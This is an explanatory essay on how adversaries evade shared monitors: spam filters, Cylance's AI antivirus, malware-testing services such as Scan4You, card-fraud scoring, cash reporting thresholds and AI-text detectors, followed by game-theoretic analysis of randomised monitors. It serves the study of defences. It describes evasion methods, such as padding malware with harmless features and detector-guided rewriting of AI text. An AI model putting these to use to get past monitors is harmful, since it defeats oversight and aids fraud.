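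The number of messages is also large for a single mailbox, and if each person's filter learns from that person's own mail, the spammer may need to start again for every recipient. Paul Graham, a programmer who helped popularize Bayesian filters, argued in 2002 that the most useful words for a spammer are names of the recipient's friends and terms from the recipient's work, which an outsider can't easily guess. Similar differences between recipients protected Proofpoint's second engine.

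Graham-Cumming concluded that defenders could trivially defeat this kind of testing by denying spammers any feedback, including delivery failure notices. Thirteen years later, Proofpoint's scores still leaked through returned mail. Denying feedback is even harder for a public email provider, because a spammer can open an account there and see which messages reach the inbox.

 

### A model on every customer's machine

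With antivirus software, the adversary can often obtain the monitor itself. CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product built around a neural network, and its maker, Cylance, ranked about eighth among antivirus companies. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the product examined about 4 million features and scored each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). It recorded the scores in a log file on the user's machine.

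Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber obtained a copy of Cylance's AI-based antivirus software. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware* describes how they studied its logs and code, along with Cylance's patents and public talks. The analysis, the evasion and the blog post together took about a week. The researchers could test the software on their own machines, so Cylance received no probes it could have noticed.

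The weakness came from trying to reduce false alarms. Cylance had made allowances for certain legitimate programs, and the model gave too much weight to features associated with one of them. Adding the same harmless material to malicious files made most of them look safe without changing what they did. The score of WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545.

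Skylight reported that the change worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019. It also tested 384 other files, and press reports put the success rate on these between 83% and almost 90%. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, gives a rate of about 85%, and a rate of 50% from Cylance's internal tests. Skylight and Cylance may have tested different files, which could explain much of the gap.

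The disagreement matters little to an attacker with a private copy, who can discard the files that fail before attacking anyone. If half of all altered files pass, and each file's result is independent of the others, an attacker who alters four malicious files has a 94% chance that at least one will pass. The CERT Coordination Center also judged that the effort would be low at either rate.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that Skylight had found a universal bypass and said the problem affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. Skylight had anticipated part of that objection by running malicious files on a test machine with the product switched on, and the product did not stop them. Cylance's chief scientist told Vice that the product also used signatures and fixed rules, but that the AI took precedence.

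Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without warning Cylance, though it withheld some details. By 21 July, Cylance had fixed the scoring on its own servers and promised an update for customers' machines within days. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes Cylance as saying that it added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect features with disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

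Cylance could repair the flaw for all its customers in days, but only because it knew about it. It normally retrained the model about every six months, and customers could choose not to install the new version. A criminal who found the same weakness and used it sparingly might have been able to exploit it for much longer.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published method and make similar ones harder to find, but it thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. It based this judgment on experience with other neural networks, such as those for facial recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes evasion harder. Demetrio and colleagues later evaded two published malware classifiers in experiments, which makes the judgment more plausible.

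CERT also warned that the method for finding manipulable features would probably work on other companies' products. Ashkenazy agreed about the method but doubted that the same addition would work on them. Skylight tested only Cylance, so the case shows that one evasion worked across one vendor's customers but provides no evidence that it would work against other vendors' products.

### Testing as a paid service

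Scan4You let criminals test files against about 30 antivirus products without having to buy and maintain the products themselves. Customers uploaded a file and saw which products flagged it. The Daily Beast's *Russian National Jurijs Martisevs Pleads Guilty to Aiding Massive Hacks in US* describes how a file's author could keep changing it until few or none did.

Legitimate scanning services also run files through many antivirus products, but they share the results with the antivirus companies, which can then learn to detect the files. Scan4You promised not to share anything, so its customers could test as many failed versions as they liked without helping those companies improve their detection.

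Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* reports that the service charged 15 cents for a single scan or $30 a month for 100,000 scans. A search that took 20,000 scans would use only a fifth of the monthly allowance. With 30 products per scan, the full allowance would return 3 million verdicts, at a thousandth of a cent each.

Prices this low weaken the protection that comes from using different monitors, because that protection depends on each search for an evasion being expensive. Scan4You had already paid to assemble the products, and its customers could test a file against all of them at once. They could see the result for each product, so they didn't have to rely on an evasion that worked against one also working against another. They still had to change the file, and a file that passes 30 products is presumably harder to make than one that passes a single product.

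Scan4you was popular but not especially lucrative. It ran from at least 2009 to 2016 and had at least thousands of users, according to the Justice Department's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. Symantec's *Scan4You Masterminds Found Guilty by U.S. Court* puts the number of users at 30,000 or more. Trend Micro estimated that the service could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013, equivalent to 500 monthly subscriptions.

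One customer used Scan4You while developing Citadel, malware that infected over 11 million computers and led to more than $500 million in fraud losses. Citadel's developer connected the service directly to the toolkit, so criminals who used the toolkit could test files as a routine step in production, without visiting the website.

In May 2018, a US jury convicted Ruslans Bondars, who ran the technical side, of conspiracy and computer intrusion offences. His partner, Jurijs Martisevs, had pleaded guilty in March. The court sentenced Bondars to 168 months in prison and found a loss of $20.5 billion. The Fourth Circuit appeals court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars* (2020).

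### What the antivirus companies could see

Scan4You's promise of secrecy was only partly true. The service switched off the connections that antivirus products use to report scanned files to their makers. But it also let customers check whether security companies had blacklisted a web address, and those checks reached Trend Micro's servers.

Trend Micro's *Operators of Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Convicted* describes how the company watched these checks from 2012, even though the testing service was supposed to hide them from companies like Trend Micro. Malware authors usually checked their web addresses shortly before a campaign, so Trend Micro could often block the addresses before the criminals used them. The company did not get the same view of the files.

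When Scan4You went offline in May 2017, Trend Micro expected its customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the only other major service still running. Web address checks on VirusCheckMate did not grow noticeably, and Trend Micro concluded that most customers had stopped using public testing services. Some may instead have begun testing privately, or moved to services whose checks Trend Micro could not see.

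Services that let criminals test malware against antivirus software were still operating in 2025. The Justice Department's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that US authorities, working with Dutch and Finnish police, seized four domains and their server on 27 May 2025. One of the four was AVCheck, which Dutch police called one of the largest services of its kind. The others offered crypting, which means altering malware to make it harder for antivirus software to recognise. A criminal could use crypting to change a file, then use AVCheck to find out whether the change had worked.

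According to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, criminals had used the crypting sites for more than a decade, and crypting services cost $15 to $1,000. The FBI linked one of the sites to the ransomware group Ryuk and to at least 37 other investigations. These links come from warrant applications, whereas prosecutors had to prove the case against Scan4You to a jury.

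### The retail breach

The best-known crime connected with Scan4You is the 2013 theft of about 40 million card numbers from American shoppers, including Target customers. The Justice Department states that a Scan4You customer used the service to test malware later used in the theft, and that the theft cost one retailer about $292 million.

Testimony at the trial suggested that Scan4You played a smaller role in the Target breach. The Los Angeles Times' *Hacker linked to Target data breach gets 14 years in prison* reports testimony that the hacker did not use Scan4You to get into Target's system or steal the information. A Verizon expert who had helped investigate the breach said the tested files were probably meant to find where Target stored payment information.

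Bondars's lawyers added that the hacker had also run the malware through a mainstream scanning service, and that Target's own security system had detected the breach but the company ignored the warning. If Target did ignore a warning, a better antivirus product might have made no difference. The defence had an interest in making this argument, and the judge was not persuaded that Bondars was unaware of the harm his customers did.

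Both accounts can be true, because the hacker may have tested part of the toolkit on Scan4You and still have been able to carry out the theft without the service. For the same reason, the court's figure of $20.5 billion, a finding made for sentencing, can't be used to estimate how much crime the service made possible.

### From cases to frequencies

Vendors confirmed the weaknesses in Proofpoint and Cylance, and thousands of people used Scan4You. These cases show that adversaries probe commercial monitors, and that enough of them will pay for help to keep several services in business. The public cases are too poor a sample to show how often adversaries succeed. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that Skylight chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download, and that it had tried and failed to obtain a CrowdStrike product. Researchers can't publish case reports on products they can't obtain,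 however weak or strong those products are. They also have little reason to announce failed attacks, and criminals have a strong incentive to hide evasions that still work.

It is harder still to tell how much of the damage came from many computers sharing the same antivirus products. Citadel infected 11 million computers, but many of them may have had outdated antivirus software or none. To isolate the effect of sharing, someone would have to compare infection rates on computers running popular products with those on similar computers running products that no testing service covered. If malware the criminals had tested infected 3% of the first group and 1% of the second, sharing would be a plausible cause. If it infected 3% of both, the testing would have gained the criminals little.

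If testing had been helping malware get past antivirus products, those products should have caught a larger share of new malware after Scan4You closed in May 2017, at least until malware writers found another way to test. Trend Micro's count of web address checks shows that fewer people were using public services, but it doesn't measure whether their malware became easier to catch.

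## Observation of fraud, reporting thresholds and AI-text detectors

People who evade monitors rarely admit it, but card payments, bank deposits and student essays are so numerous that researchers can look for evasion in the totals. In all three settings, many institutions apply a common test, and the people subject to it adjust their behavior. The totals are easy to misread because other factors also change, including the amount of fraud, the quality of detection and who takes part. The clearest measurements come from legal thresholds, where everyone knows the boundary in advance.

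### Card testing

Stolen card details are often incomplete or out of date, so criminals test them before using or selling them. The spring edition of Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) describes a test called enumeration, in which software guesses a card's number, security code or expiry date by attempting online payments. If a payment goes through, the guess was right. Visa's *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices* (2023) notes that criminals then sell the working details. Tests tend to be small. According to *Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud* (2025), an attack usually begins with several small transactions, followed by sudden large ones.

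Each test mainly probes the card and only incidentally the fraud monitor. A decline could mean that the details are wrong, the account is empty or the fraud score is too high, and the criminal often can't tell which. An approval shows that the details work and that the monitor accepted the payment, but it reveals much less about whether the monitor would accept one a hundred times as large.

Visa attributes about $1.1 billion of later fraud in one year to enumeration. *Fighting card enumeration fraud*, a paper from the payment processor FIS, puts global card fraud losses at $33.41 billion in 2024, so enumeration on Visa's network would account for roughly 3% of the total. Visa counted hundreds of millions of suspected test payments in the second half of 2024, 22% more than in the previous half-year. The number of card accounts tested rose by only 8%, so there were about 13% more tests per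 account. Criminals may have needed more attempts because monitors had improved, but they may also have started with worse data, or Visa may have recognised more of the tests.

### One score for many banks

PYMNTS's *Visa Adds Generative AI-Powered Tool to Combat Enumeration Attacks* describes a score that Visa offers to the banks that issue its cards. The score estimates, in real time, whether a payment is part of an enumeration attack, and each bank decides when to block. Like the businesses that use Stripe's Radar, these banks can set different thresholds but share the score's weaknesses. The advantage is that Visa can see a series of guesses that a criminal has spread over many shops.

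Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) states that the company blocked 13% more enumeration attacks in the second half of 2025, while losses from enumeration were 16% lower than a year earlier. Visa also identified nearly $1 billion in attempted scams, in which criminals persuade cardholders to make the payment themselves, and concludes that attackers are moving to less defended targets. This is plausible, because a payment by the real cardholder looks normal to most fraud monitors. But Visa had recently set up a team to look for scams, and a new team would find more even if the number of scams had not changed. Visa also has a commercial interest in showing that its defences work.

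The best evidence of adjustment in Visa's reports concerns cards on phones. When someone adds a card to a phone, the phone stores a token, a substitute number that it uses to pay. Criminals trick cardholders into revealing a one-time passcode and then add the card to their own phones. Visa separately tracks fraud in the first seven days after a token's activation, and the rate of this fraud fell by 29% in 2024. That year, Visa also saw criminals increasingly wait a week or more before spending. It advised banks to apply the same rules to a token's first payment, however late, as to a payment right after activation, which suggests that some banks had been checking new tokens more strictly than old ones.

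The 29% fall could have come from criminals waiting or from banks getting better at stopping them from adding cards. Fraud from the eighth day onwards should have risen if criminals were waiting, but fallen if banks had improved. Visa's observations of individual schemes suggest that criminals were waiting.

Criminals also hold on to stolen card details. The fall edition of Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) examined card data from two criminal marketplaces, BidenCash and B1ack's Stash, and linked 85–93% of the accounts to enumeration attacks at least 12 months earlier. Visa believes criminals let the details age to avoid detection. Some of the cards may have been old stock that nobody had bought.

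### Spending stolen cards on information

A fraudster with a batch of stolen cards has to decide how many to use to learn what the monitor accepts. Suppose there are 100 cards, each good for one purchase. A small purchase is worth 30 and succeeds 90% of the time, so using every card this way earns about 2,700. A larger purchase is worth 300, but the fraudster doesn't know how often it succeeds. Trying it with ten cards means giving up about 270 from small purchases. If four of the ten succeed, the fraudster can expect about 10,800 from making larger purchases with the other 90 cards. If none succeeds, the fraudster can go back to small purchases and has lost only the 270.

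Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, is designed for this kind of trade-off. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) used it to build an attack on card-fraud monitors that maximises the fraudster's reward. They tested it on three datasets against two fraud detection systems and found it effective against both, even under the severe limits they placed on the attacker.

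Those limits matter because earlier studies assumed the attacker knew more. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes an attacker with three possible levels of knowledge. Even at the lowest level, the attacker knew the previous transactions on each stolen card and had a dataset similar to the one used to build the monitor. A thief who buys card numbers online would normally have neither. Lunghi and colleagues designed their attack to need much less knowledge. Their experiments show that software could learn to evade fraud monitors by making ordinary purchases, but they don't measure how many criminals use such software. They also tested the attack on datasets, without cardholders who might phone the bank or investigators who might notice the pattern.

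### Staying under a published line

Nobody needs to probe for a legal threshold, because it is public. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set this amount in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties were still pressing for a higher threshold in July 2026.

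Structuring, or smurfing, means splitting cash into smaller amounts to avoid a report. For example, someone with $27,000 could make three deposits of $9,000 on different days or at different banks. Congress made this a crime in 1986. Under the rule quoted by the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, guilt depends on purpose, so a person can be guilty without going over $10,000 at any one bank on any one day.

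Criminals can mix illegal cash with the takings of a business such as a restaurant to explain large deposits. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) examined ten years of suspicious activity reports and found a statistically significant rise in structuring after many cash businesses closed in spring 2020. The timing suggests that some criminals switched to structuring when mixing cash became harder. But the reports record only what banks found suspicious, and a deposit that looked normal when shops were open may have stood out once they had closed.

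Economists measure bunching, an unusual number of transactions just below a threshold, so that they don't have to rely on suspicion. *How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025) measures bunching on cryptocurrency exchanges, where customers trade coins such as Bitcoin for ordinary money. International standards from 2019 require exchanges to check a customer's identity for transactions of at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Several countries adopted that threshold, while the United States and Australia required checks on every customer, and some exchanges faced no rules. Nershi collected trades from 22 exchanges over about two months in 2020.

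The method sorts trades into bands 10 dollars wide and fits a smooth curve to the number in each band, leaving out the ten bands just below the threshold. The curve predicts how many trades those ten bands would contain if nobody were avoiding the checks. The measure of bunching is then:

*b* = (extra trades in the ten bands) / (expected trades in an average band)

If the curve predicts 100 trades per band and the ten bands contain 1,300 in total, there are 300 extra trades and *b* is 3.

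At exchanges with the threshold, *b* was mostly between 2 and 3, and about 8 for trades between Bitcoin and yen. The formula expresses excess trades as a multiple of the number expected in a single band, so these values correspond to roughly 20 to 80% more trades than expected over the ten bands, rather than the two to eight times more that Nershi describes. One Estonian exchange had a *b* of 58.8, or nearly seven times as many trades as expected over the ten bands.

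The comparisons make the study convincing. Exchanges that checked everyone and exchanges that checked nobody had no significant excess of trades just below 1,000. If people simply liked amounts such as 990, those exchanges should have had an excess too. Nershi also tested 500 and 1,500, round numbers with no legal significance, and mostly found no bunching below them at the exchanges with the threshold. Trades between yen and the cryptocurrency Ethereum were an exception, with bunching below 500 and 1,500 but not below 1,000.

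The British Virgin Islands introduced the 1,000-dollar rule on 10 July 2020, during the study. The share of trades in the last 10 dollars below the threshold then rose, relative to unregulated exchanges, by 7.6 percentage points for Bitcoin and 3.4 for Ethereum. These are large changes, because a 10-dollar band would contain only 2% of the trades if they were spread evenly over the 500-dollar range. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Nershi had only nine days of data from before the change and didn't know when the exchanges began checking, and Bitcoin trades there had already been bunching below the threshold.

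Nershi's design can separate a response to the rule from a preference for round numbers, but it can't identify customers' motives. The identity check was free, quick and needed only once, so inconvenience is probably not the main reason for avoiding it. Criminals want to hide their identities, but so do some honest customers who care about privacy. The records also don't identify customers, so one person who splits 5,000 into six trades looks the same as six people who each reduce one trade slightly.

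### When only the monitoring changes

A Spanish tax rule comes closer to isolating the effect of a monitor. A special unit of the tax authority monitors firms with annual revenue above €6 million and has more auditors per taxpayer than the rest of the authority. Firms on both sides of that threshold pay the same taxes under the same procedures. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied accounts from 1995 to 2007 that covered more than 80% of registered firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million.

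Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found clear bunching just below €6 million. On average, firms reduced their reported revenue by €94,000, or about 1.6%. Many firms near the threshold don't respond at all, perhaps because hiding revenue is difficult, so the average understates the reduction by those that do. Their estimate for the firms that did respond is €276,000 to €520,000.

A firm can get below the threshold by selling less or by reporting less. Firms just below it reported spending a higher share of revenue on materials and a lower share on wages than firms above it. If they had only chosen to stay small, both shares should have been lower. The pattern fits firms that hide sales, exaggerate their purchases and pay some wages off the books. It rules out the explanation that firms only reduced their actual business, but it doesn't show how much of the response was evasion.

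Bunching was stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops and restaurants. Sales to other businesses leave records that auditors can check against the buyer's accounts, so extra auditors are a greater threat to firms that make such sales. Firms evidently responded to how much auditors could discover as well as to where the threshold was.

Liu, Lockwood and colleagues (2019) found in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* that British firms bunched below the turnover at which they must register for value-added tax, yet almost half of the firms below it had registered voluntarily. A count of everyone near a threshold therefore mixes people who want to avoid what it triggers with people who choose it.

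### A line the bank keeps secret

Banks also set their own thresholds for reviewing transactions and keep them confidential. Alerts go to a bank officer, so customers get little feedback that could help them find the thresholds. If criminals learned a threshold anyway, perhaps from an employee, transactions should bunch below it. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023), in *Searching for Smurfs*, looked for this bunching at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients where Jensen also worked. They examined about 300,000 transactions of two types, mostly from 2019, and found no sign of it.

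The method behind this result could have missed small amounts of smurfing. In simulations, it always detected smurfing when launderers split up 0.5% of all transactions. At 0.1%, it detected smurfing in the more common type of transaction under two of three settings, but never in the rarer type. For the rarer type, 0.1% would be about 50 large transactions a year, enough for a small laundering operation.

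The method also fitted the real data less well than the simulated data. For the rarer type, one estimate was −3.22%, so there were clearly fewer transactions below the threshold, relative to those above it, than the fitted curve predicted. In the simulations, splitting up 0.5% of transactions raised the estimate by about 1.5 points. An error of 3 points in the curve could therefore have hidden real smurfing on that scale.

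Jensen and colleagues ran a second test that didn't use the curve. The bank later abolished one of the thresholds, so they compared a month of transactions before the change with the same period a year later. The two sets didn't differ significantly, but with roughly 4,000 transactions in each, the test would usually miss a shift involving much less than 3% of them.

The contrast with Nershi's result is consistent with secrecy working, but the two studies cover different countries, customers and products. Launderers who don't know a threshold may also stay far below it to be safe, which Jensen and colleagues note requires extra transactions. They would then be adjusting to the monitor without producing any bunching, though secrecy would still have made laundering more expensive.

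### How widely institutions share AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Some measure how predictable the words are to a language model, and others are classifiers trained on examples of both kinds of writing. Universities and schools often get them from the same few companies. Turnitin, which many already used to find plagiarism, has published data from its detector on school and college assignments. Of the assignments checked, 11% appeared to contain at least 20% AI writing, and 3% at least 80% (Education Week, 2024).

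Turnitin reaches well beyond one country. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* mentions a Turnitin report comparing American, Australian and British students. Such comparisons don't measure how many institutions rely on each detector, and that number would determine how far a single evasion could spread.

A stable detection rate is hard to interpret because Turnitin can only count the AI writing that its detector finds. If 11% of essays appear partly AI-written two years in a row, students' habits may not have changed, or twice as many students may be using AI while half of them have learned to avoid detection.

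### Testing and rewriting before submission

Unlike a bank's alert thresholds, many AI-text detectors are open to the public. A student can paste in an essay, read the score and change the text before handing it in, much as malware authors do with paid scanning services. The university never sees the failed versions. In a student survey in Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’*, 8% said they had used AI to generate a whole piece of graded work and edited it before submission, and another 3% said they had submitted one unedited. The survey doesn't establish how many of the 8% were editing to get past a detector and how many to improve the essay.

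Records from the detectors themselves have a similar problem. Quetext sells a detector, and its *Writing Integrity Report* shows that the share of documents flagged as probable AI writing fell from 97.04% in 2025 to 84.64% in 2026. People choose which documents to upload, and with flag rates this high, those documents can't be typical of writing in general. The rate may have fallen because writers became better at disguising AI text, but it would also fall if more people began checking work they had written themselves.

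Experiments can measure the effect of rewriting directly, because researchers know which texts came from AI and can test them before and after. Rewriting makes detection harder even when it isn't intended to evade detectors. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which trained classifiers lost about 12 to 13 percentage points of accuracy after ChatGPT's answers were translated, summarised or paraphrased.

Humanisers, programs that rewrite AI text to resemble human writing, can have a much larger effect. AcademicJobs reports that the commercial detector GPTZero caught 99.73% of ordinary AI text but only 60.04% of humanised text in *DAMAGE*, a 2025 paper by Masrour and colleagues. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), which used published research abstracts, more than 96% of humanised AI rewrites got past GPTZero and Pangram, another commercial detector. If that rate holds for each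 detector separately, at least 92% got past both. The two studies used different texts, so the difference in GPTZero's detection rate, 60% in one and under 4% in the other, doesn't show that the detector became worse.

Rewriting AI text without feedback from a detector can make it easier to detect. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that rewriting by a Mistral language model often had this effect because it increased the variety of words. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites research in which plain paraphrasing also made text easier for one detector to flag, while paraphrasing guided by a detector's output evaded even robust detectors. Graham-Cumming's spam experiments showed the same difference between random words and words tested against the filter.

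These experiments isolate the effect of rewriting on a detector's verdict, but they don't measure how often students rewrite AI text or whether they search for a particular detector's boundary. A humaniser that evades two detectors may exploit a weakness they share, or it may make the text so similar to ordinary human writing that no detector could catch it without also flagging many honest writers.

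### Honest writers near the boundary

Detectors already flag many people who have done nothing wrong. The essay *AI detection pushed my students to use AI* cites a 2023 Stanford finding that detectors misclassified more than half of a set of essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Newer detectors may do better on such essays, but the line between permitted and forbidden help has become harder to draw. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 64–80% of texts with only light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. The paper considers such editing acceptable and warns that English learners who use AI to translate their work face an added risk. Some courses forbid even light AI editing, but the University of Kentucky's *AI Detectors* points out that a detector's score can't show whether AI wrote a paragraph or only tidied up a student's own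 draft.

Sharing a detector can concentrate these mistakes on the same people. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and each student writes 40 essays during a degree. If the errors fall at random, about a third of honest students will be flagged at least once, but very few will be flagged several times. If the errors depend entirely on writing style, 1% of honest students will have every essay flagged, in every course and at every university that uses the detector.

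Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) describes a YouGov poll in which three-quarters of British students who use AI felt stressed that a detector might wrongly flag their work. The poll was commissioned by Studiosity, a company that sells student support, and didn't measure this stress among students who don't use AI.

Honest writers also adjust to the boundary. In the essay about AI detection, a teacher at the City University of New York describes a student who had heard that em dashes could trigger detectors. To protect herself, she began running her writing through AI tools to see how it would register, which was how she started using generative AI. To a detector company, her tests would look much like those of a student trying to disguise an AI-written essay.

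## Randomised monitors in theory and in tests

Spammers, malware authors and students can test an input in advance because most monitors give the same input the same verdict every time. A randomised monitor makes its verdict depend partly on a random draw that the adversary cannot see, so an evasion that passed once may fail the next time. How much this helps depends on how often the institution repeats the draw and how much a failed attempt harms the adversary.

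### A game with two monitors

Suppose an institution owns two monitors, A and B, and an adversary has two evasions. Evasion *a* gets past only A, and evasion *b* gets past only B. If the institution always uses A, the adversary sends *a* and always gets through. If it chooses the monitor for each input by tossing a fair coin, a single attempt gets through half the time, even when the adversary knows both monitors and the coin toss. A biased coin protects less well, because an adversary who knows that the institution picks A 70% of the time can send *a* and get through 70% of the time.

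The adversary can also toss a coin to choose between *a* and *b*, which guarantees a success rate of one half however the institution chooses its monitor. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) treat attacks on a set of image classifiers as a game of this kind and give a method for computing the best random mixture of attacks.

Halving the success rate of one attempt does little against an adversary who can try again. With a fresh toss each time, five attempts all fail with probability 1/32, so at least one passes 97% of the time. The adversary doesn't need *b* and can resend *a* each time.

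The institution could instead choose between A and B once, in secret, and keep its choice. Suppose a hundred institutions do this independently. The table shows how many of them the adversary gets past, on average, under each arrangement.

| Evasions the adversary has | Attempts at each institution | Fresh draw for every input | One secret draw per institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* only | 1 | 50 | 50 |
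| *a* only | 5 | 97 | 50 |
| *a* and *b* | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| *a* and *b* | 2 | 75 | 100 |

With fixed draws, evasion *a* never works at the institutions that chose B, but with fresh draws, repeated attempts eventually succeed at every institution. If a search costs 50,000 and each institution yields 2,000, as in the earlier example, an adversary who found only *a* and made five attempts at each institution would earn a profit of about 144,000 against fresh draws and 50,000 against fixed ones.

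Fixed draws do worse than fresh draws once the adversary has both evasions. If *a* fails, the institution must be using B, so *b* will pass, and so will every later input built the same way. Fresh draws keep stopping half of the adversary's inputs. The draws also have to be independent across institutions. If a vendor makes one draw for all its customers, the adversary can learn the result at one institution and use it at the rest.

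A moving defence, which redraws the monitor from time to time, falls between these two arrangements. An adversary with both evasions can keep using the one that worked last and switch when it fails. If the institution redraws after every *T* attempts, the share of attempts that get through is 1 − 1/(2*T*). That is 50% if it redraws after every attempt, 75% after every two and 95% after every ten. An institution that redraws once a month would therefore barely slow down an adversary who makes hundreds of attempts a day.

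### Penalties for failed attempts

The 97% figure assumes that failures are free. Suppose instead that each failure gets the adversary caught, and out of the game, with probability *r*. If an attempt passes with probability *q*, the chance of getting through before being caught is:

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*)

With a fair coin, this is 83% if one failure in five leads to capture and 50% if every failure does. If *q* is 1, the formula gives 100% whatever *r* is, so penalties cannot deter an adversary whose evasion never fails. Randomising can make the evasion fail some of the time, but that can deter the adversary only if failure carries a penalty.

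Suppose a successful input earns the adversary 2,000 and a failed one costs 2,500 in lost accounts and cards. With a fresh coin toss for each attempt, the adversary loses 250 per attempt on average, so a rational adversary stays away. With a fixed draw, an adversary who has both evasions fails at most once. Over 20 attempts at one institution, the expected profit is 37,750, compared with an expected loss of 5,000 with fresh tosses. Spammers lose almost nothing when a message fails, so a coin toss alone would hardly deter them.

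Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a game that penalises the attacker for being detected and the defender for false alarms. The attacker keeps the proceeds even when detected, as when a malicious app earns money before the app store removes it. They find that the defender must randomise, and should do so by drawing a threshold at random and flagging inputs whose value to the attacker exceeds it.

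Suppose an attacker loses 1,000 when detected. If the defender flags everything worth more than 700, the attacker can take 700 each time without being caught. If the defender instead draws the threshold uniformly from between 200 and 1,200, an attack worth 200 always passes. One worth 700 is flagged half the time, so its average payoff is 700 − 500 = 200. One worth 1,200 is always flagged, so its payoff is 1,200 − 1,000 = 200. The average payoff is the same throughout this range, so the attacker no longer gains by aiming just below a threshold. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* starts from the same weakness of fixed thresholds and models it using detectors' measured false-alarm and detection rates.

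To set the odds correctly, the defender needs to know roughly what each attack is worth. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) extend this work to defenders who are uncertain about the attacker. They show that a defender who receives feedback after each decision can learn a policy online with very little extra loss compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Fraud departments often learn of a missed fraud only weeks later, so they would learn more slowly.

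### Why a fixed choice invites a reply

In the two-monitor game, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the institution uses A, the adversary sends *a*. The institution's best reply is to switch to B, but then the adversary switches to *b*, and the institution should return to A. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that a similar cycle occurs in a much more general setting, where the defender can choose any continuous scoring rule and the adversary can change each input by a limited amount.

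The adversary's best attack moves only the inputs that are close enough to the boundary to be pushed across it. The defender's best reply is to change the verdict in the region where those inputs land. This creates a new boundary close to some inputs that were previously safe from attack, so the adversary has a reason to change the attack. When both sides make fixed choices, at least one of them can always do better by switching, so no Nash equilibrium exists.

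The theorem requires a penalty, however small, for unnecessary attacks. An adversary who alters every input, even when this doesn't help, can leave the defender with no useful reply, which produces a trivial equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues exclude this case by penalising the adversary for either the number of inputs altered or the size of the changes.

They also proved that, for any single classifier, randomly mixing it with the best reply to its strongest attack does better in the worst case. In their illustration, the adversary can successfully attack eight points near a boundary. Moving the boundary stops five of these attacks but makes four others possible, leaving seven. Mixing two boundaries equally leaves two old attacks that always work, and six old and three new ones that work half the time. The average number of successes is then 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

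A corollary about transfer is that an attack designed to work on every possible classifier is never as good as one tailored to the classifier in use. The theorem doesn't quantify the difference, so institutions with similar monitors can take little reassurance from it.

### Equal odds or no randomising

An institution with two monitors of different quality might expect to use the better one most of the time. Vorobeychik and Li found that this is seldom the best policy. In their basic model, the defender wants few errors of its own and many errors in the adversary's copy. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which the monitors disagree, *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ the error rates of the worse and the better monitor, and *β* the weight the defender gives to preventing copying. The defender should randomise equally if

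*β*Δ > (1 − *β*)(*ε*₁ − *ε*₂)

and should otherwise use only the better monitor, except in a tie. If the monitors disagree on 4% of inputs and have error rates of 3% and 2%, equal odds are best when *β* is one half, but the better monitor alone is best when *β* is one tenth. Intermediate odds don't help because each extra percentage point given to the worse monitor has the same cost and the same benefit, until the odds are equal. Beyond that point, the adversary's copy becomes more accurate again.

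The result also depends on the kind of attack. Vorobeychik and Li find that choosing between the monitors with equal odds is best against targeted attacks, in which an adversary carefully builds one evasion, while using the better monitor alone is usually best against indiscriminate attacks, which affect inputs broadly. They consider much spam closer to an indiscriminate attack, and emails written to deceive a particular person closer to a targeted one.

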